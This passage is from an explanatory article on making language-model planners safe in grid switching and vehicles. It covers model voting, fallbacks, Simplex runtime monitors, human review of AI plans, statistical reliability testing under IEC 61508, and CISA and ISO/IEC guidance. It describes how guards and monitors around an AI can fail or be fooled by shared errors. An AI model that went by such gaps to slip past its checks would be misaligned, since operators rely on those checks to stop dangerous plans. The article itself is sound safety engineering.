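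Consensus would be most useful against mistakes that the plan check has no rule for and that the planners don't share, such as a sequence of steps that needlessly leaves a district with only one supply.

Before building a voting system, a team can use a labelled sample and Chen's co-failure ceiling to estimate the most that voting could gain over the best single model. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions. Allowing for sampling error, a vote could gain at most 5.8 percentage points. The core experiments on these models cost about $47.

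That limit concerns accuracy, but a safety-critical system can also benefit from abstaining when its planners disagree. Its engineers should therefore use the same labelled sample to count the bad plans that pass the check but that the planners disagree on. The worked example has ten such plans.

### Fallbacks, and when stopping is dangerous

Before the first command, the fallback is to do nothing, so L2 stays in service and the crew waits. Once a plan has started, the safest response depends on how far it has got. Suppose B3 and B4 are open and the meter still shows a voltage. Closing both breakers would return the network to its starting state, but it could also energise equipment that somebody has begun to work on. The system should leave the breakers as they are and call the control room, and the crew should treat the line as live.

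In other situations, waiting does harm. An overloaded line can overheat and trip, which pushes its current onto neighbouring lines and may overload those too. A car that stops in the fast lane because its planner has abstained is in more danger than one that keeps moving. CISA tells operators to build in ways to return control to conventional automation or people, and to set thresholds for doing so.

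The *Simplex* pattern, a form of runtime assurance, is designed for systems that cannot just stop. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe. For the car, the simple controller might only steer to the hard shoulder and brake, so the monitor has to switch while there is still room to do so. If it switches too early, however, the complex controller is rarely used.

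For switching work, the simple controller could be a library of sequences, one for each line, that engineers have approved in advance. The library would apply only when the network is in its normal arrangement, and it would repeat any mistakes in the diagram unless somebody had checked the sequences against the equipment on site.

### How well people review a machine's plans

The most common fallback is a person. CISA expects human oversight to catch errors, but warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. False alarms add to their workload and distract them. The guidance gives no error rates for human reviewers, so an organization would have to measure those of its own reviewers.

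In the worked example, a reviewer would probably be more useful on the 2,560 requests that don't pass every layer than on the 7,440 plans that do. Of the plans that pass, 40 are bad, or one in 186, so a reviewer who approved all of them would be right 99.5% of the time and would rarely see a mistake to learn from. The other 2,560 requests include 960 with a wrong first plan.

If a reviewer must approve every plan, the review is one more factor in the chain. Testing it with obvious mistakes would overstate its value, so the test should use bad plans that passed the earlier layers. It should run on a training console, where nobody can execute the plans by accident.

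A reviewer with different information can find problems that another check cannot. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The model used orbital images and slope data to choose the waypoints. Before sending the commands, the engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

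The process used several of the layers described here, but no vote between different models. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude wrote its commands in the rover's own XML-based language and criticised its own route before the simulation. The engineers then made minor changes. They adjusted the route in one narrow corridor because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples more clearly. Nobody on Earth could step in during the drive, since a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, but the rover has its own navigation system for steering around obstacles between waypoints.

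The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic makes the model, so its account is not neutral, but the change to the route is an example of human review that worked.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it handles n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. These approximations are poor for very small samples; for two trials without a failure, such as the two Mars drives, the exact 95% limit is 78%.

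IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how often they may fail dangerously. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, works out the failure-free record that each level would take at 95% confidence:

| Level | Failures allowed per use | Uses without failure | Failures allowed per hour | Hours without failure |
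|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The limits per use are for functions that a system needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A planner that handles five jobs a day falls under the limits per hour. Its operators could collect 30 successes in six days, but the record required for SIL 1 under the hourly limit would take 34 years at one site, or one year at 34 identical sites. The worked example's failure rate of 0.4% per request would fall within SIL 2 under the limits per use. At five requests a day, however, it means a bad plan every 50 days on average,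 which is about 80 times too often for SIL 1 under the hourly limit if every bad plan is dangerous.

These limits apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware. Ladkin notes that the standard sets no numerical target for software alone. The standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

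Littlewood and Strigini mention an even stricter requirement, for aircraft equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, even if it combines several separately written versions.

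### Why past successes may not count

The arithmetic also depends on conditions that are easy to break. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires a constant chance of failure, future inputs with the same distribution as past ones, and a record that misses no failures. It applies the method only to deterministic programs that keep no state between requests. A planner that samples its tokens, or whose output depends on the server's cache, is not such a program.

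Hidden influences can also make a record unreliable. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of test requests in a day, but it makes the record of failures less trustworthy. A simulator built from the out-of-date diagram would count the hospital plan as a success. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that cheap computing has removed much of the limit on the number of tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results now matter more.

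After a model update, the count of successes must restart from zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different program. A new prompt or schema can also reset the count. The plan check's miss rate must be measured again, even if the check is unchanged, because the new planner sends it different plans. Of the earlier evidence, only a proof about the check still applies.

If a provider replaces its model every six months, a control room with five jobs a day would collect about 900 plans between updates, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 300 per plan. Running a stored copy of the model with deterministic inference keeps the program fixed for longer. After an update, engineers can run saved requests through the new model and compare the plans. This finds many new faults quickly, but it is still a simulated test.

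### What the standards permit

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It leaves other roles open to them, mainly in business systems, where they may work on data exported from the control network. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers using AI inside a safety function, using AI to help design one, and using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC is preparing a successor series, TS 22440, and closed comments on the committee draft of its third part in April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses in the scope of the new series.

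Using a language model inside the safety function looks very hard to justify under IEC 61508. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a message from Ladkin, who says nobody he knows working on the standard's next edition sees a way for deep neural networks to meet its software requirements. Many of these people are instead working on TS 22440, which is meant to describe how such networks can be used when enclosed by other components. This is one expert's account of his colleagues' views, but it is consistent with CISA's position.

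A planner behind a plan check and a runtime monitor fits the arrangement in which conventional functions guard the AI. The planner can then be wrong fairly often, because the safety claim depends on the guard. The guard needs the evidence of reliability, since it has to stop every dangerous plan the planner actually sends it, including those that come from a shared mistake.

Published designs often lack such evidence or even the guard itself. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that work on language models in vehicle control is largely conceptual and omits the assurance details that standards and regulation require. Its tests of steering by language models found further shortcomings. Taukoor and colleagues describe an interface by Hofmann and others through which a language model changes the settings of a spray-coating machine. The interface has no safety check between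 the model and the controller, although its designers note that one could be added.
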